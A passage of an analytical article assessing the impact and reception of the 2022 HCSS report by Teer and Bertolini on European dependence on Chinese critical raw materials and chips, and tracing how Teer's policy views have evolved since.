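Governments have carried out several of the recommendations, but mostly because they already planned to. The Dutch government adopted a raw materials strategy in December 2022, two months after the short version of the report came out. Ministers had already announced the strategy, and Teer and Bertolini wrote their advice for it. HCSS had also consulted foreign ministry officials, so the study may have influenced the details. The coalition agreement had already promised a National Security Council, and Teer and Bertolini only urged the government to set it up sooner.

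Work on the EU's main laws also began before the report. The European Commission proposed the anti-coercion instrument in 2021 and the Chips Act in February 2022, and von der Leyen announced the Critical Raw Materials Act that September, a month before HCSS published the report. The Chips Act took effect in September 2023, the anti-coercion instrument became law at the end of that year, and the Critical Raw Materials Act took effect in May 2024.

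In August 2023 TSMC agreed to build a fab in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. This closely matches the advice, but "Reaching Breaking Point" had advised Europe to "continue" its push for such a plant, so the effort was already under way before the report was written.

Proposals that went beyond existing plans have had less success. The Dutch government still licenses ASML's exports itself, and the "NATO for Trade" has not been created. The MATCH Act, an American bill that would restrict ASML further, suggests that joining earlier controls has not given the Netherlands much influence over new ones.

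It is also doubtful how much the new laws have achieved. The EU has picked 47 "strategic projects" for raw materials on its own territory and 13 elsewhere, according to Moumtsakis's *The EU's strategic dependence on critical raw materials*. In a policy brief for a research centre at the Free University of Brussels, Teer (2025) expects many of the 47 to produce results only in the 2030s and notes that they still need large-scale funding and protection against cheap Chinese exports. In June 2026 the EU's trade commissioner was still promising a tool to reduce reliance on China, according to Euronews' *Trade commissioner pledges 'new tool' to diversify suppliers* (2026).

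The situation with chips is similar. The Chips Act set a target for Europe to reach 20% of world production by 2030. SEMI (2025), an industry association, calls the law bold and timely but notes that Europe's share of chip manufacturing has fallen over the past two decades. In 2026 the Commission proposed a successor, Chips Act 2.0.

*Advancing European Mineral Security* (Patrahau, Rademaker and colleagues, 2023), an HCSS study that Teer contributed to and that was written for the foreign ministry, covers some of the practical obstacles Dutch companies described. In more than 30 interviews, the most urgent problem was negative public opinion, followed by poor dialogue with the government and then by slow decisions and fragmented responsibilities. This was almost a year after the government had adopted its strategy, which suggests that the "top-down approach" HCSS wanted had yet to reach the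 companies. The Netherlands mainly processes steel, with some manganese, silica, baryte and zinc, so Rotterdam would have little existing capacity to build on as a refining hub for the metals HCSS studied.

### Reception

The report received friendly attention but little scrutiny in the Netherlands. *Het Financieele Dagblad*, the main Dutch business newspaper, covered it at the end of October 2022 under a headline about chip materials from risky countries. The excerpt HCSS republished summarises the findings without disputing them, and Teer recommended the article on Twitter as a nice two-page summary.

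A week earlier, Teer had discussed the subject with Bart Groothuis, a liberal member of the European Parliament, on *De Strateeg* (2022), a podcast that the radio station BNR makes with HCSS. Groothuis's appearance shows political interest in the subject, but a podcast that HCSS helps make is hardly an independent test of its work.

The government posted Teer and Bertolini's study on its website on 31 October 2022. The China Knowledge Network, which gathers research on China for Dutch ministries, lists the study as number 21 in its series and reprints the abstract, but neither page includes an assessment.

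Parliament took an interest in Teer's later research. According to HCSS, a House of Representatives committee commissioned a team he led to produce scenarios for a Taiwan crisis. The Senate's website also carries the 2023 study by Patrahau and colleagues. These examples show that politicians valued such work, but not that they used the 2022 report.

Independent criticism of the report is hard to find. The closest is a wider debate about "de-risking", the EU's policy of reducing dangerous dependencies on China without ending trade. In an essay for HCSS from around the end of 2023, Teer cited Viking Bohman of the Swedish National China Centre and the historian Chris Miller, who doubted that governments can steer a cycle of retaliation towards a good outcome. Their objection also applies to the HCSS strategy, which relies on Europe being able to reduce its dependence gradually while the balance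 holds. Teer added that a military crisis in East Asia could bring a much more abrupt split.

### Teer's views since 2022

In April 2024 Teer moved to the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), an EU agency whose papers express their authors' own views. He is the sole author of two EUISS papers, *Tech War 2.0* and *Beijing's critical raw material weapon*. His basic plan is still to deter China now and replace its supplies later, but he has changed his mind about several parts of it.

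The largest change concerns prices. The 2022 proposals dealt mostly with supply, through permits, investment, subsidies and training, and barely addressed how a European refinery would survive if Chinese competitors undercut it. Teer now wants Europe and its partners to set a joint price floor, which would guarantee producers a minimum price. Tariffs and rules for government purchases would then favour materials from Europe and its partners. Public purchases make up 14% of the EU's economy, so the purchasing rules could create a large market. He warns that subsidising every strategic industry instead would risk the "Sovietisation" of European economies. The new proposals fill a gap in the earlier advice, as the idle gallium plants outside China show.

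Teer also now sees more motives behind China's restrictions. In May 2025 he still described Beijing as answering each American restriction or tariff with new controls. A year later he argued that China also uses licences to map foreign defence industries and to seek concessions on unrelated matters, such as the EU's tariffs on electric cars. If he is right, restraint over chip technology would protect Europe less than the 2022 report implied, because China would have other reasons to restrict supplies.

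Teer also no longer describes the two sides as balanced. He points out that American controls keep the most advanced chips from China but leave it with simpler ones, whereas a shortage of rare earths or basic chips can stop whole industries. He does not expect current Western efforts to replace Chinese production within the next decade.

His advice on deterrence has become more forceful as a result. In 2022 he and Bertolini recommended private warnings. *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon* (Teer, 2026), a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations in the US, recommends that the G7 countries threaten tighter limits on China's access to their markets and chip technology. EUISS papers from 2025 and 2026 also urge the EU to activate its anti-coercion instrument.

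By Teer's own account, China slashed its mineral exports in 2025 partly because the US was threatening far stricter technology controls, including on ASML. A threat of chip restrictions therefore helped provoke the kind of export cuts that he now wants such threats to prevent. He could answer that the US acted alone, whereas he proposes a joint threat that depends on what China does with its exports. But Europe would need the US to join that threat and stick to it, and in 2025 the US relaxed its own chip controls when minerals ran short.
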